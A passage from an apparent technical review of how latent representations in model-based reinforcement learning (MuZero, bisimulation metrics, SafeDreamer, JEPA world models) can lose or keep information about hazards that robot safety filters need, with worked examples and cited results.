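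The merger preserves value equivalence only if each policy in Π behaves the same way in both corridors. A policy that stops on the right and continues on the left earns different rewards in the two, so a model that is value equivalent for this policy must represent them differently. However, MuZero's policy takes the latent as input. Once the corridors share latents, the agent behaves differently in them only by chance, so its data contain little that would separate them again.

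### Penalties that carry safety information

The obvious repair is to subtract something from the reward when the robot touches the person. Let p be the penalty and q the share of visits to the merged latent in which contact occurs. The best single prediction for the merged latent is −qp, and its average squared error is

q(1 − q)p²

This is how much the encoder reduces its loss by separating the two states. MuZero uses squared error for rewards and values in board games but a cross-entropy loss in Atari, where the numbers would differ. The last column of the table assumes noise in the reward with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives roughly the number of visits, including at least one contact, after which the average difference in reward would be twice its standard error.

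| Penalty | Share of visits with contact | Added squared error | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0475 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.000475 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.00000475 | 8,400 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

An encoder can easily detect a penalty of 1 on 5% of visits. With a penalty of 0.01, merging the states adds only about 0.000005 to the squared error, while the noise contributes 0.01, about 2,000 times as much. The value loss adds a similar amount at each of the seven earlier steps, because the values there include the coming penalty, but the total is only about 0.00004. An encoder could learn the difference with unlimited data, but in practice larger errors elsewhere are likely to dominate training.

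Predicting a strong penalty has an advantage over reconstructing pixels because the penalty does not depend on an object's area or contrast in the image. If touching a nail on the floor is penalized, training encourages the encoder to keep information about the nail equally whether it covers nine pixels or nine hundred. Crumbs incur no penalty, so training does not encourage the encoder to keep information about them.

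But rewards are sums whose terms can cancel. Suppose the right-hand corridor gives a shortcut bonus in the same step as the contact, and the bonus equals the penalty. The net reward is then zero in both corridors, so once again, merging them adds no prediction error, however large the penalty is.

If the bonus arrives two steps after the contact and is just large enough to offset the penalty after discounting, the reward at step eight now differs between the corridors. MuZero trains on rewards up to five steps ahead, so the latents have to differ from step three onward. At steps one and two, the values and all rewards within five steps are the same, so the corridors can still share latents there. The latent then determines whether the robot is touching the person, but at the entrance, where turning back is easiest, it does not determine whether going on will lead to contact.

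A hazard that the reward penalizes can be easy to read from a policy's activations. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the 30-dimensional activations of a policy that flies several small quadrotors through a room of obstacles. The classifier predicts whether a collision will follow within a set number of steps, and it is right about 98% of the time.

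The reward in this case penalized collisions and near misses, and training replayed the moments before crashes more often than other moments. The policy also received a small grid of distances to nearby obstacles as input, so its encoder didn't have to find them in an image. The policy was trained without a world model. The result supports the first row of the table, but it doesn't show that policies keep collision information without being trained to, and it has no bearing on hazards that the reward omits.

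Das and colleagues also used the classifier to change the policy's behavior. When the classifier flagged an activation, a second network replaced that activation with a prediction of what it would become closer to a crash, which made the policy swerve earlier. In 2,600 simulated setups in which the original policy had crashed at least once, total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583. So the activations contained information that could be used to prevent many of the original policy's crashes.

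### When costs reveal the whole state

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a classical setting, rewards alone are enough under an exact condition. The state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost, which is the negative of the reward, is quadratic in the state and the action. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train an encoder only to predict costs summed over several steps. They prove that, with enough data, this yields a nearly optimal controller.

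The proof needs an assumption called cost observability. Without noise, any nonzero state must produce a positive cost within a fixed number of steps, so every direction in which the state can vary eventually affects the cost.

Suppose a robot arm has two state variables, its distance d from a target and its motor's temperature h above normal, and its sensors can read both. Each variable shrinks by 10% per step, and the cost is d². If the temperature doesn't affect the arm's movement, no sum of costs depends on h, so the costs don't determine the full state. An encoder trained on costs therefore need not keep the temperature, and the latent may not contain enough information to tell whether the motor is too hot.

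Now let a warm motor push the arm off target, so that h adds 0.1h to the distance at the next step. The cost over two steps is

d² + (0.9d + 0.1h)² = 1.81d² + 0.18dh + 0.01h²

This depends on h even though the cost at the first step does not. An encoder that predicts it correctly for every d and h has to keep both. Tian and colleagues likewise conclude that, in practice, a single cost may reveal too little about the state and a sum over several steps can reveal more. MuZero's value target is such a sum. The temperature's own term is still 181 times smaller than the distance's, so noise can hide it just as it can hide a small penalty.

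The second part of the work, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues published under the same title in 2026, covers systems whose rules stay fixed over time. If cost observability and some standard conditions hold, the encoder approximately recovers the best linear estimate of the full state, up to a rotation or reflection and a known kind of rescaling. These operations never merge states, so a latent trained only on costs determines every predicate that the state estimate determines, including predicates nobody listed. Few robots satisfy cost observability. The example of the person in the corridor conflicts with the idea behind it, because touching them never adds to the cost.

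Tian and colleagues also found a problem in a version modeled on MuZero, where the predictor is trained only to predict costs. If the cost is the squared length of the latent, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a cost of 25, so the predictor can output a rotated copy of the encoder's latent without any error in the cost. They suggest training on transitions over several steps, or aligning the coordinates in some other way. In a safety filter, a collision classifier fitted to the encoder's latents could misclassify the rotated ones, even though both contain the same information.

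### Inside trained MuZero models

Real training doesn't reach zero loss, so He and colleagues measured how close it gets. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps that training covered and for the agent's own behavior. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

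He and colleagues then tested how well the models supported planning. MuZero's learned policy normally steers the search toward familiar actions. When they removed this guidance and estimated values with random play inside the model, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although the same search worked with a perfect model. So the learned policy partly protects MuZero from its model's errors by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

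A safety filter often has no such protection. It must evaluate any action a planner proposes, including emergency maneuvers that the agent rarely performs. He and colleagues found the largest errors in these cases. Their study concerns predicted rewards, so it doesn't show directly whether the latents had lost any physical facts.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero to examine its latents, and trained models on Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder accurately reconstructed the stones in familiar board game positions. It could not reconstruct the ball in Breakout or clearly reconstruct any moving object in Ms. Pacman, and the ball in Pong was blurry.

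The encoder probably kept what the agent needed to know about the missing ball, but in a form that the decoder failed to turn into pixels. The agent scored 359 points in Breakout, close to the 383 of a version without a decoder, and it could hardly have done so without information about where the ball was going.

The experiment also provides little evidence about latents trained on reward and value alone, because the decoder's loss shaped the encoder too. In the Atari games, that loss had a weight of 25. In Breakout, weights of 15 or less gave mostly incorrect pictures. If anything, one would expect latents trained without the decoder's loss to contain less visual detail.

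Gomoku gave the clearest example of how a latent can support accurate value predictions even when its decoder cannot reconstruct the board clearly. MuZero's search sometimes continues after the game has ended because the model has no rule that stops it. In one example, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for such impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for up to about ten steps past the end of the game.

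Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength partly to its search, which averages the values of many predicted latents. In the board games, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, which helps MuZero choose a move. Averaging is less useful for a safety predicate, because wrongly predicting contact in one corridor does not correct a wrong prediction that another is clear.

Later models often supplement MuZero's three targets. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), EfficientZero adds a loss for the difference between the predicted next latent and the one the encoder produces. This should reduce the mismatch that Tian and colleagues identified, and it gives the encoder a training signal besides reward. The section on next-latent prediction covers whether that signal preserves information about hazards.

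### A separate cost signal

The standard response to the two-corridor problem is to separate safety from the reward. At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost, and the cost is positive when something unsafe happens. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost below a limit b. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process.

If the latent must also predict the cost, the shortcut bonus can no longer hide the contact. With a cost of 1 on 5% of visits, merging the corridors adds 0.0475 to the squared error of the cost prediction, regardless of the reward. A reward penalty uses one number to control both what the encoder learns and how the robot behaves. With a separate cost, the prediction weight affects what the encoder learns and the limit b governs the robot's behavior, so a designer can set a high weight without making the robot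 more cautious.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) introduced Safe SLAC, an early design of this kind. Its latent model learns to predict rewards and safety violations from images. A safety critic, a network that estimates future cost as a value function estimates future reward, then guides the policy. On SafetyGym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, Safe SLAC often earned more reward than competing methods while satisfying the safety constraint. It balances reward against cost with a multiplier that rises when the agent exceeds its cost limit, and in the DoggoGoal1 task the results were sensitive to how fast the multiplier adapted.

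Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added costs to DreamerV3. Decoders predict the image, the reward and the cost from the latent, and two critics estimate future reward and future cost. One version of the system plans before every action:

1. It generates many action sequences and uses the world model to predict the reward and cost of each.
2. It counts the sequences whose estimated cost stays below the limit.
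3. If there are too few of them, it favors the sequences with the lowest cost. Otherwise it considers only the safe ones and favors those with the highest reward.
4. It generates new sequences close to the best ones, repeats the process several times, and carries out the first action of the result.

A second version also subtracts a multiple of the long-term cost when it ranks the safe sequences. A third version trains a policy in advance on imagined 15-step sequences, which makes it faster in use.

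Huang and colleagues report "nearly zero-cost performance" on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, with both images and simpler sensor readings as input. They write that earlier world-model methods, including Safe SLAC, did not achieve this in several environments because they modeled the agent's present or future safety inaccurately. The approach has since spread to other areas, such as self-driving, where *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses DreamerV3 to generate imagined drives with explicit safety indicators for training a policy.

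These results are good evidence that agents can learn to avoid listed hazards, but weaker evidence that their latents keep safety-relevant information. SafeDreamer also reconstructs images, so its success can't be credited to cost prediction alone. Total cost is also measured only in the situations that the agent's own policy leads to, and a cautious policy may rarely enter states where a faulty latent would matter. In a maze experiment described later, training the encoder jointly on safety labels helped little.

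The cost signal also changes what the latent learns about the future. A cost critic estimates an expected sum of costs, whereas the recursion of Nakamura and colleagues computes the worst margin along the best available path. A 1% chance of a collision with a cost of 1 has the same expected cost as a certain scrape with a cost of 0.01, so the critic's target does not distinguish them. SafeDreamer's check in step 2 averages the predicted cost over the planning horizon and scales it up to a whole episode. This avoids errors in the cost critic, but the estimate misses hazards just beyond the horizon.

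In Grimm and colleagues' terms, a listed hazard is one more function in 𝒱. On the grid of 100 cells, requiring the model to predict contact correctly for every cell and move adds 400 equations, or about 1% of the 39,600 free numbers in the transition table. This requirement preserves information about contact and anything that helps predict it. If the left-hand corridor has a puddle and the cost covers only people, training the encoder to predict the cost does not push it to keep information about the puddle.

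Adding the puddle to the same cost may make the latent stop distinguishing the two corridors. If slipping and touching a person both have a cost of 1 and happen at the same step, the corridors again have identical rewards and costs. The latent still determines whether something unsafe is happening, which is enough for a filter that treats the two hazards alike. A filter that should accept a wet floor when the only alternative is hitting a person needs a latent trained with a separate cost for each hazard.

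## Latents trained by bisimulation

Bisimulation training encourages an encoder to merge two corridors that bring the same rewards, whereas MuZero's loss only allows it. The training moves two states toward the same latent when they behave alike, which in most versions means that the same actions lead to the same rewards. The aim is to make the encoder robust to irrelevant changes. A robot's camera records clouds, shadows and building fronts that don't matter to its task, and an encoder that discards them should work better when they change.

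### From equal behavior to a distance

The best-known method is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. It builds on an older definition. Sort all states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy, for every action a,

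R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every class G

R is the reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in class G. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. The condition on P is the sufficiency test of Sakcak and colleagues, with probabilities in place of deterministic outcomes. Bisimulation is stricter than value equivalence, which concerns only expected values.

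In a continuous world almost no two states pass, because a difference of 0.001 in one reward is enough to separate them. A bisimulation metric therefore replaces the verdict with a distance:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(d)(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If both next states are certain, W is the distance d between them. Since d appears on both sides, the formula defines it as a fixed point. One can compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so there is only one solution. If only one action is available, and two states bring the same rewards except for a difference of 1 at the third step, their distance at γ = 0.9 is 0.9² = 0.81.

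The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. DBC uses an on-policy version, which averages rewards and transitions over the actions that the agent's own policy π takes:

d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ W(d_π)(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|t))

Training repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws a batch of stored transitions and pairs it with a shuffled copy of itself.
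3. For each pair i and j, the encoder reduces the loss (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂)², where W₂ compares the predicted distributions of the two next latents.
4. The predictor learns to forecast the next latent as a Gaussian distribution, for which W₂ has a simple formula.

The value function's training signal also reaches the encoder, so a DBC latent is partly a value-trained latent too.

### What the distance guarantees

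Bisimulation metrics bound differences in value:

|V_π(s) − V_π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t)

The values of two states differ by at most the gap in immediate reward plus γ times the gap in expected later value. The recursion for d_π adds up these gaps, so states with nearby latents have similar values, provided the latent distances match the metric.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the error from grouping states. If each group has radius ε and the latent distances are off by at most L, the optimal values in the grouped model are off by at most

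2(ε + L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

Here c is the weight on future differences and 1 − c is the weight on the reward term, so distances range from 0 to 1 when rewards do. If γ and c are both 0.99, the bound allows an error of 20 even when ε + L is only 0.001, although values are at most 100. The bound gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it is too loose to certify a trained encoder.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation latent encodes information about all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning every variable that affects it now or later, and about nothing else. They expect a latent trained for walking to work for running too, but not for picking up objects, because the objects don't affect the walking reward. An exact bisimulation latent would likewise omit a hazard that doesn't affect the reward.

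The latent may keep only part of the information about a variable, even if that variable is a causal ancestor of the reward. Suppose a welding robot loses reward in proportion to how far a metal plate is from 200 °C, and the plate drifts back toward 200 °C equally fast from either side whatever the robot does. A plate at 190 °C and one at 210 °C then lead to the same future rewards. These two states are bisimilar, so the latent does not determine whether the plate is above 205 °C.

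### A hazard the reward leaves out

In the two-corridor example, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the charger, matching steps of the two corridors have a bisimulation distance of zero. Suppose an encoder still keeps a trace of the person at step eight in the right corridor, so that the two latents for that step are 0.3 apart, while those for step nine coincide. The bisimulation loss for the step-eight pair is 0.3² = 0.09, and merging the two latents reduces it to zero. MuZero's loss can be zero whether or not the latents are merged, so of the two losses, only the bisimulation loss penalizes the trace.

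When the penalty for contact is small, the latents with and without the person should be close together. With a penalty of 0.01, the two latents for step eight should lie 0.01 apart. By comparison, steps eight and nine of the same corridor should lie 1.71 apart if the robot only moves forward and collects its reward on leaving step ten. An encoder whose distances are accurate to within 1% of 1.71, or about 0.017, can still fail to distinguish whether the person is there.

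Zhang and colleagues used this kind of reward in a driving test in the simulator CARLA. The agent earned 1 for each meter it drove along a highway, lost 0.0001 for each newton-second of impact, and was also penalized for steering. They compared DBC with DeepMDP, an earlier latent model, and with SAC, a standard algorithm that in this test learned directly from the images.

| Method | Average distance | Crash intensity |
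|---|---|---|
| DBC | 179 m | 2,673 |
| DeepMDP | 107 m | 1,958 |
| SAC | 123 m | 4,604 |

DBC drove furthest but crashed harder than DeepMDP, although its impact per meter driven was slightly lower. An impact of 2,673 newton-seconds reduces the reward by only as much as 27 cm of progress adds, so training did little to make the encoder track impacts precisely.

In a map of DBC's latents from the same test, scenes with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues call these differences irrelevant to the task, which is true for the reward they used. But a car that must hit a wall rather than an occupied vehicle would need a latent that distinguishes the two.

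### An action the policy never takes

The on-policy metric can miss a hazard even if the reward penalizes it heavily. Suppose a delivery robot passes the same junction on two floors of a building. Under its policy, it always drives straight on and receives a reward of 0. On one floor, a left turn leads into an empty alcove and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for the lost time. On the other, it leads down a staircase and incurs a penalty of 10. The floors are otherwise identical.

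A metric that compares every action puts the two junctions at least 9.9 apart, but the on-policy distance is zero because the policy never turns left. If it turned left once in 1,000 visits, the gap in average reward would be 0.0099. So the better the policy gets at avoiding the stairs, the closer together the metric places the two latents. DBC trains on stored transitions, so records of early, clumsy driving may slow this convergence.

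A safety filter needs the information that fades from the latent, because another planner may propose the left turn. If the two junctions share a latent, their fiber is contaminated for that action, since turning left is safe at one and causes a fall at the other. The metric that takes the maximum over actions avoids this when the reward accounts for the fall, but it requires a lot of computation.

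Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fix a related fault in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the policy picks at random between two actions in each of two states. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but the rewarded action differs between the states. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the on-policy distance between them is zero. The revised metric averages the reward gap over all pairs of actions instead of comparing the two averages, which raises the distance to 0.59 at γ = 0.9. They also let the balance between present and future differences adapt during training, and report better policies on simulated control and manipulation tasks.

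The revised metric hardly helps at the junction. It still averages over the policy's own actions, so if the policy turns left one time in 1,000, the immediate gap rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0101. The metric also does not use safety labels.

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases its metric on controllability, meaning what the agent's actions can bring about over time. Such a metric should separate the staircase from the alcove, because the robot can drive back out of the alcove but not the staircase. Latents trained with it are less likely to keep information about a person whom the robot can brush past without slowing down.

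### When all rewards look alike

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) prove in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that no on-policy bisimulation distance can exceed the largest difference in expected reward between two states, divided by 1 − γ. Early in training, an agent may not have found any reward. If every state its policy reaches has an expected reward of zero, every distance between those states is zero, and the ideal encoder gives them all the same latent. This failure is known as embedding collapse. The latent then can't determine any predicate that is true in some of those states and false in others.

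Rare rewards bring the latents close to this point. For deterministic motion that has settled into a steady pattern, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that

average distance = average reward gap / (1 − γ)

The reason is that the successors of a random pair of states are themselves a random pair, so the average distance D must satisfy D = gap + γD, where gap is the average difference in reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 in one state out of 1,000 and nothing elsewhere. Two random states then differ in reward about 0.2% of the time, so the gap is 0.002. At γ = 0.9 the average distance is 0.02, although distances could reach 10. The latent states have to encode everything else, including information about any hazard, in differences of that size.

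The opposite failure, embedding explosion, comes from the learned predictor. If its predictions stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 and γ is 0.9, each update multiplies the target distances by 1.08, so after 100 updates they are about 2,200 times as large.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried three remedies. They limited the length of latents and predictions to what the true metric allows. They gave the agent an extra, capped reward for reaching states that its predictor forecast badly. They also trained the latents so that one could predict from them which action led from one state to the next, a task called inverse dynamics.

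In a pole-balancing task with the rewarded range of angles cut to 1% of its usual size, DBC's latents exploded and it failed, while limiting their length kept them stable and let the agent solve the task. When the input included random numbers, SAC failed as well, but the agent with both the limit and the extra reward still succeeded. In a noisy version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, every method without the extra reward stayed near zero, and DBC with the extra reward but without the limit was unstable. Adding inverse dynamics then made learning faster and steadier. On a simulated robot task with sparse reward and a video playing in the background, DBC made no progress, while the repaired version learned.

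These experiments measure reward, and the latents that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tracked in the pole task exploded rather than collapsed. The evidence for collapse is mainly the proof, along with a check that the ratio of average distance to average reward gap matched the prediction. The remedies also keep latents apart for reasons unrelated to harm. The extra reward fades once the predictor has learned the environment, and inverse dynamics leaves out whatever the agent cannot influence, which can include a bystander. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information the agent treats as unrelated to its task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

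*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) revises the metric to prevent collapse by replacing each reward with a random draw from a predicted distribution whose spread σ cannot fall below a set minimum. Two draws with the same mean differ by 2σ/√π on average, so at σ = 0.1 the expected gap is 0.11 even when both true rewards are zero. But if σ is the same everywhere, adding a person to a corridor produces the same expected gap as changing its wallpaper. The noise then keeps the distances from vanishing but gives the encoder no information about which differences matter. The method uses no safety labels because it is designed to help agents explore when rewards are sparse.

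*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the reward. It works with joint-embedding models such as DINO-WM, the world model from the Skittles experiment. Its encoder reduces each of DINOv2's 196 patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32. The loss pulls the distance between two latents toward γ times the distance between their predicted successors. If all distances are finite, the only metric that satisfies this rule exactly is zero everywhere.

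An additional loss term therefore keeps the latents apart by requiring them to vary. Toso and colleagues apply it selectively, because the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most mainly reflects background and layout, which they want the encoder to drop. The encoder could easily treat a puddle that never moves as layout and drop it too.

In their tests, the model that discards this kind of information held up better when the scene's appearance changed. In a maze task, the new model reached the goal in 78% of runs with the original background, against 80% for DINO-WM. Under five changes of appearance, DINO-WM lost 21.5% of its success rate on average and the new model lost nothing. On a pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM lost 47.6% on average and the new model lost 7.8%, though the new model started lower, at 36% against 48%. One change added colored dots that moved through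 the scene without touching the agent. Ignoring the dots is correct, but because training uses no reward and no safety labels, the loss treats a person who doesn't affect the robot's motion the same way as a dot.

### Comparing labels before rewards

Bisimulation has long been a standard tool in formal verification, where it compares states by their labels first. Two states can be equivalent only if they have the same labels, such as "touching a person", and if every action gives them the same probability of reaching each class of equivalent states. Comparing rewards is optional, and *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines versions that compare rewards, labels or both.

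States equivalent in this sense satisfy the same formulas of probabilistic temporal logic over those labels, such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the charger without touching a person on the way". This is because equivalent states have the same labels now and the same probability of reaching each class at the next step, where all members of a class again share their labels, and so on for every later step. A latent that separates the classes therefore determines both whether the robot is touching a person and whether it is bound to touch one.

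In the two corridors, the contact label separates step eight on the right from step eight on the left. Moving forward from step seven then leads to different classes, so step seven must split too, and so on back to step one. If the robot can only move forward, steps nine and ten each stay merged across the corridors. The 20 positions therefore form 18 classes, compared with 10 when only rewards count, and no shortcut bonus can cancel the difference.

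The same idea gives a metric with an extra term:

d(s, t) = c · [labels differ] + maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(d)(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

The bracket is 1 if the labels of s and t differ and 0 otherwise, and c is now the weight of the labels. Every other term is at least zero, so two states less than c apart must have the same labels. Delgrange and colleagues use a variant that takes the larger of a label term and a future term, which puts states with different labels at distance 1, the maximum.

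Future contact guarantees a smaller distance between states than current contact does. If contact is certain seven steps ahead in only one of two corridors, the distance between them is at least 0.9⁷c, or about 0.48c. If an action leads to contact at the next step with probability 0.3 from s and 0.1 from t, at least 0.2 of the probability has to move between states with different labels, so the distance is at least 0.9 × 0.2 × c = 0.18c.

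A learned encoder only approximates these distances. If every latent distance is within ε of the true one, two states with different labels have latents at least c − ε apart, so states with latents closer than that must share a label. This guarantee is vacuous once ε reaches c, or 0.48c for the contact seven steps away. Sensor loss also makes it vacuous, because if two states with identical images have different labels, ε is at least c for any encoder.

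The guarantee also depends on the worst error over all pairs, while the training loss averages over random pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, only one of which involves contact, and c is 1. If the encoder gives the contact state the same latent as an otherwise identical safe state, only the pairs that include the contact state have the wrong distance, about 0.2% of all pairs. Even if the error on each of those pairs is 1, the root mean square error over all pairs is 0.045. An encoder can therefore have an error below 5% of c by this measure and still have lost the label completely. Sampling more pairs with different labels would make such an error easier to detect.

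The label term also fails to solve the problem at the junction unless the metric keeps the maximum over actions. An on-policy version compares only the labels that the policy encounters, so the fall doesn't affect the metric if the policy never turns left.

### Copying the label into the latent

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) avoid approximating the current label by copying it from the state into the latent, a short string of bits. Some bits are reserved for the labels, and the encoder learns the rest. Two states with different labels can never share a latent, so the latent determines "touching now" exactly.

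The learned bits have to support predictions about the future. Delgrange and colleagues train a small model of how latents change, together with a simplified copy of an existing policy, and then use a standard verification algorithm to compute the chance of failure in that model. Two errors limit how far the answer applies to the real system. L_R is the average error in the reward, and L_P is the average distance between the predicted and the actual distribution of next latents. On average, a state and its latent are at a bisimulation distance of at most

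(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

The table gives their estimated upper limits on L_P for five simulated control tasks, with γ = 0.99. The third column follows from the formula. The last column gives the failure value they computed in the latent model, a probability that gives less weight to later failures.

| Task | L_P | Bound on average distance | Failure value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
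| MountainCar | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

This distance cannot exceed 1, so bounds between 15 and 68 rule out no possible value. The failure value for CartPole may be close to the truth, but the bound allows any other value too. Even with perfect reward predictions, guaranteeing an average distance of 0.1 would require an L_P of about 0.001, roughly 130 times smaller than the best figure in the table. The simplified policies recovered the performance of the originals, which is good evidence that the latents keep the information the policy depends on.

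For two particular states that share a latent, the bound is weaker still, because it multiplies the average by 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ(s) is how often the policy visits state s. If the average bound were 0.001 and the policy visited each state once in 10,000 steps, the bound for the pair would be 20. Near-accidents are rare under any sensible policy, so the guarantee is weakest for the states that matter most to a safety check. The guarantee also holds only while the simplified policy is in control, so it doesn't cover an action that another planner proposes.

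Copying the label also requires that it be available when the robot runs. In these five tasks, the encoder receives physical quantities such as positions and speeds, and a program can compute the label from them. A robot with only a camera would have to fill the reserved bit with a classifier's prediction, so its latent would indicate contact only as reliably as the classifier recognizes it.

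## Latents trained to predict the next latent

Copying a safety label into the latent requires a label, and many robot recordings contain neither labels nor rewards. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) can learn from such recordings because they need only images and actions. A JEPA has no decoder or reward network, and it learns to predict its own encoder's next output. DINO-WM, used in the Skittles experiment, is a JEPA whose encoder stays fixed while the predictor learns.

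### A target that can collapse

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor P together from scratch, with a loss of only two terms. The latent zₜ has 192 numbers, and aₜ is the action. The first term is the prediction error:

L_pred = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder produces the target zₜ₊₁, so training can reduce the prediction error by making the target easier to predict. If the encoder maps every image to the same point, the predictor is always right, but the latent contains no information about the image.

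The second term, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), prevents this by keeping the latents spread out. It comes from *LeJEPA* (2025) and works in three steps.

1. It draws random directions in latent space, 1,024 of them in LeWorldModel.
2. It projects all the latents in a training batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. It measures how far each list is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

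For a direction w, step 3 averages exp(iω w·z) over the batch at several frequencies ω. For the bell curve, this average would be exp(−ω²/2), and the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two averages. If the encoder collapses and maps every input to the origin, the average is 1 at every frequency, while the target at ω = 1 is 0.607, so the penalty is positive. If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, the latents have an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in all directions. Maes and colleagues minimize L_pred + 0.1 · SIGReg.

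*LeJEPA* offers a proof that this distribution minimizes the expected error over a broad family of later tasks, which suits a designer who doesn't yet know the task. But a safety predicate is only one task, and a low average error doesn't rule out a high error on it.

Because SIGReg fixes the spread of the latents, the encoder can't reduce the prediction error by shrinking them. It has to record things that the predictor can forecast, whereas a pixel loss favors large, bright objects. A latent coordinate with variance 1 adds to L_pred roughly the share of its variance that the predictor can't explain. If the coordinate records the position of an obstacle that stands in a different place in each recording but never moves within one, it adds nothing. If it records the position of a person who moves partly at random, with a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, it adds 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

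The loss doesn't require the encoder to keep everything that is predictable, though. In the two-corridor example, an encoder that merges the corridors still has a perfect L_pred, because each merged latent leads to the next one. The similar loss that EfficientZero adds to MuZero's therefore doesn't require the encoder to keep information about the person in the corridor either.

LeWorldModel's latents contain a lot of physical information. Maes and colleagues tested them on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block across a plane. Small nonlinear probes recovered the agent's position, the block's position and the block's angle with correlations of 0.99 or more. A linear probe reached only 0.90 for the angle.

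They also measured surprise, the gap between the predicted and the observed future. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but a sudden color change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A latent that barely responds to color may be a poor basis for detecting a hotplate that glows red, although a weak response doesn't prove that the latent lacks color information.

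### What a controller needs from the latent

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) ask in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* whether this kind of training keeps the information that a robot needs to stay upright. (Toso also led the work on JEPA-Bisim.) Their main example is a pole balanced on a cart, where a slight tilt grows until the pole falls unless the cart moves to correct it.

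Their theory covers linear systems, in which the state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B aₜ

and the latent, apart from a constant, is z = Fx. A direction v in state space is an eigenvector of A if Av = λv. Without any action, a deviation along v is multiplied by λ at every step, so it dies out if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. If |λ| = 1, it neither grows nor shrinks.

Lemma 1 assumes that actions can correct every deviation that doesn't die out by itself, and that the observations reveal the full state over time, so there is no sensor loss. A controller that receives only latents can then bring the system to rest if and only if no direction v satisfies all three of these conditions:

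Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1, Fv = 0

When no such direction exists, control theorists call the system detectable through F. Some of the safety certificates covered later also require detectability.

To see why it is necessary, suppose such a v exists and start two copies of the system at x and x + v. Their latents are equal because Fv = 0, so the controller applies the same action to both. The copies then differ by λv, which the encoder also maps to zero, so their next latents are equal too. The same argument applies at every later step, so after t steps the copies differ by λᵗv. With λ = 1.25, a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.87 in 20 steps and to about 8 in 30, and no controller that uses only latents can bring both copies to rest.

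Lemma 1 extends the argument about fibers over time. Two states can share a latent harmlessly if their difference dies out, or if it shows up in later latents. An encoder that drops the pole's angular velocity but keeps its angle can still be good enough, because a controller with memory can work out the velocity from successive angles.

### Both losses at their minimum, with the danger missing

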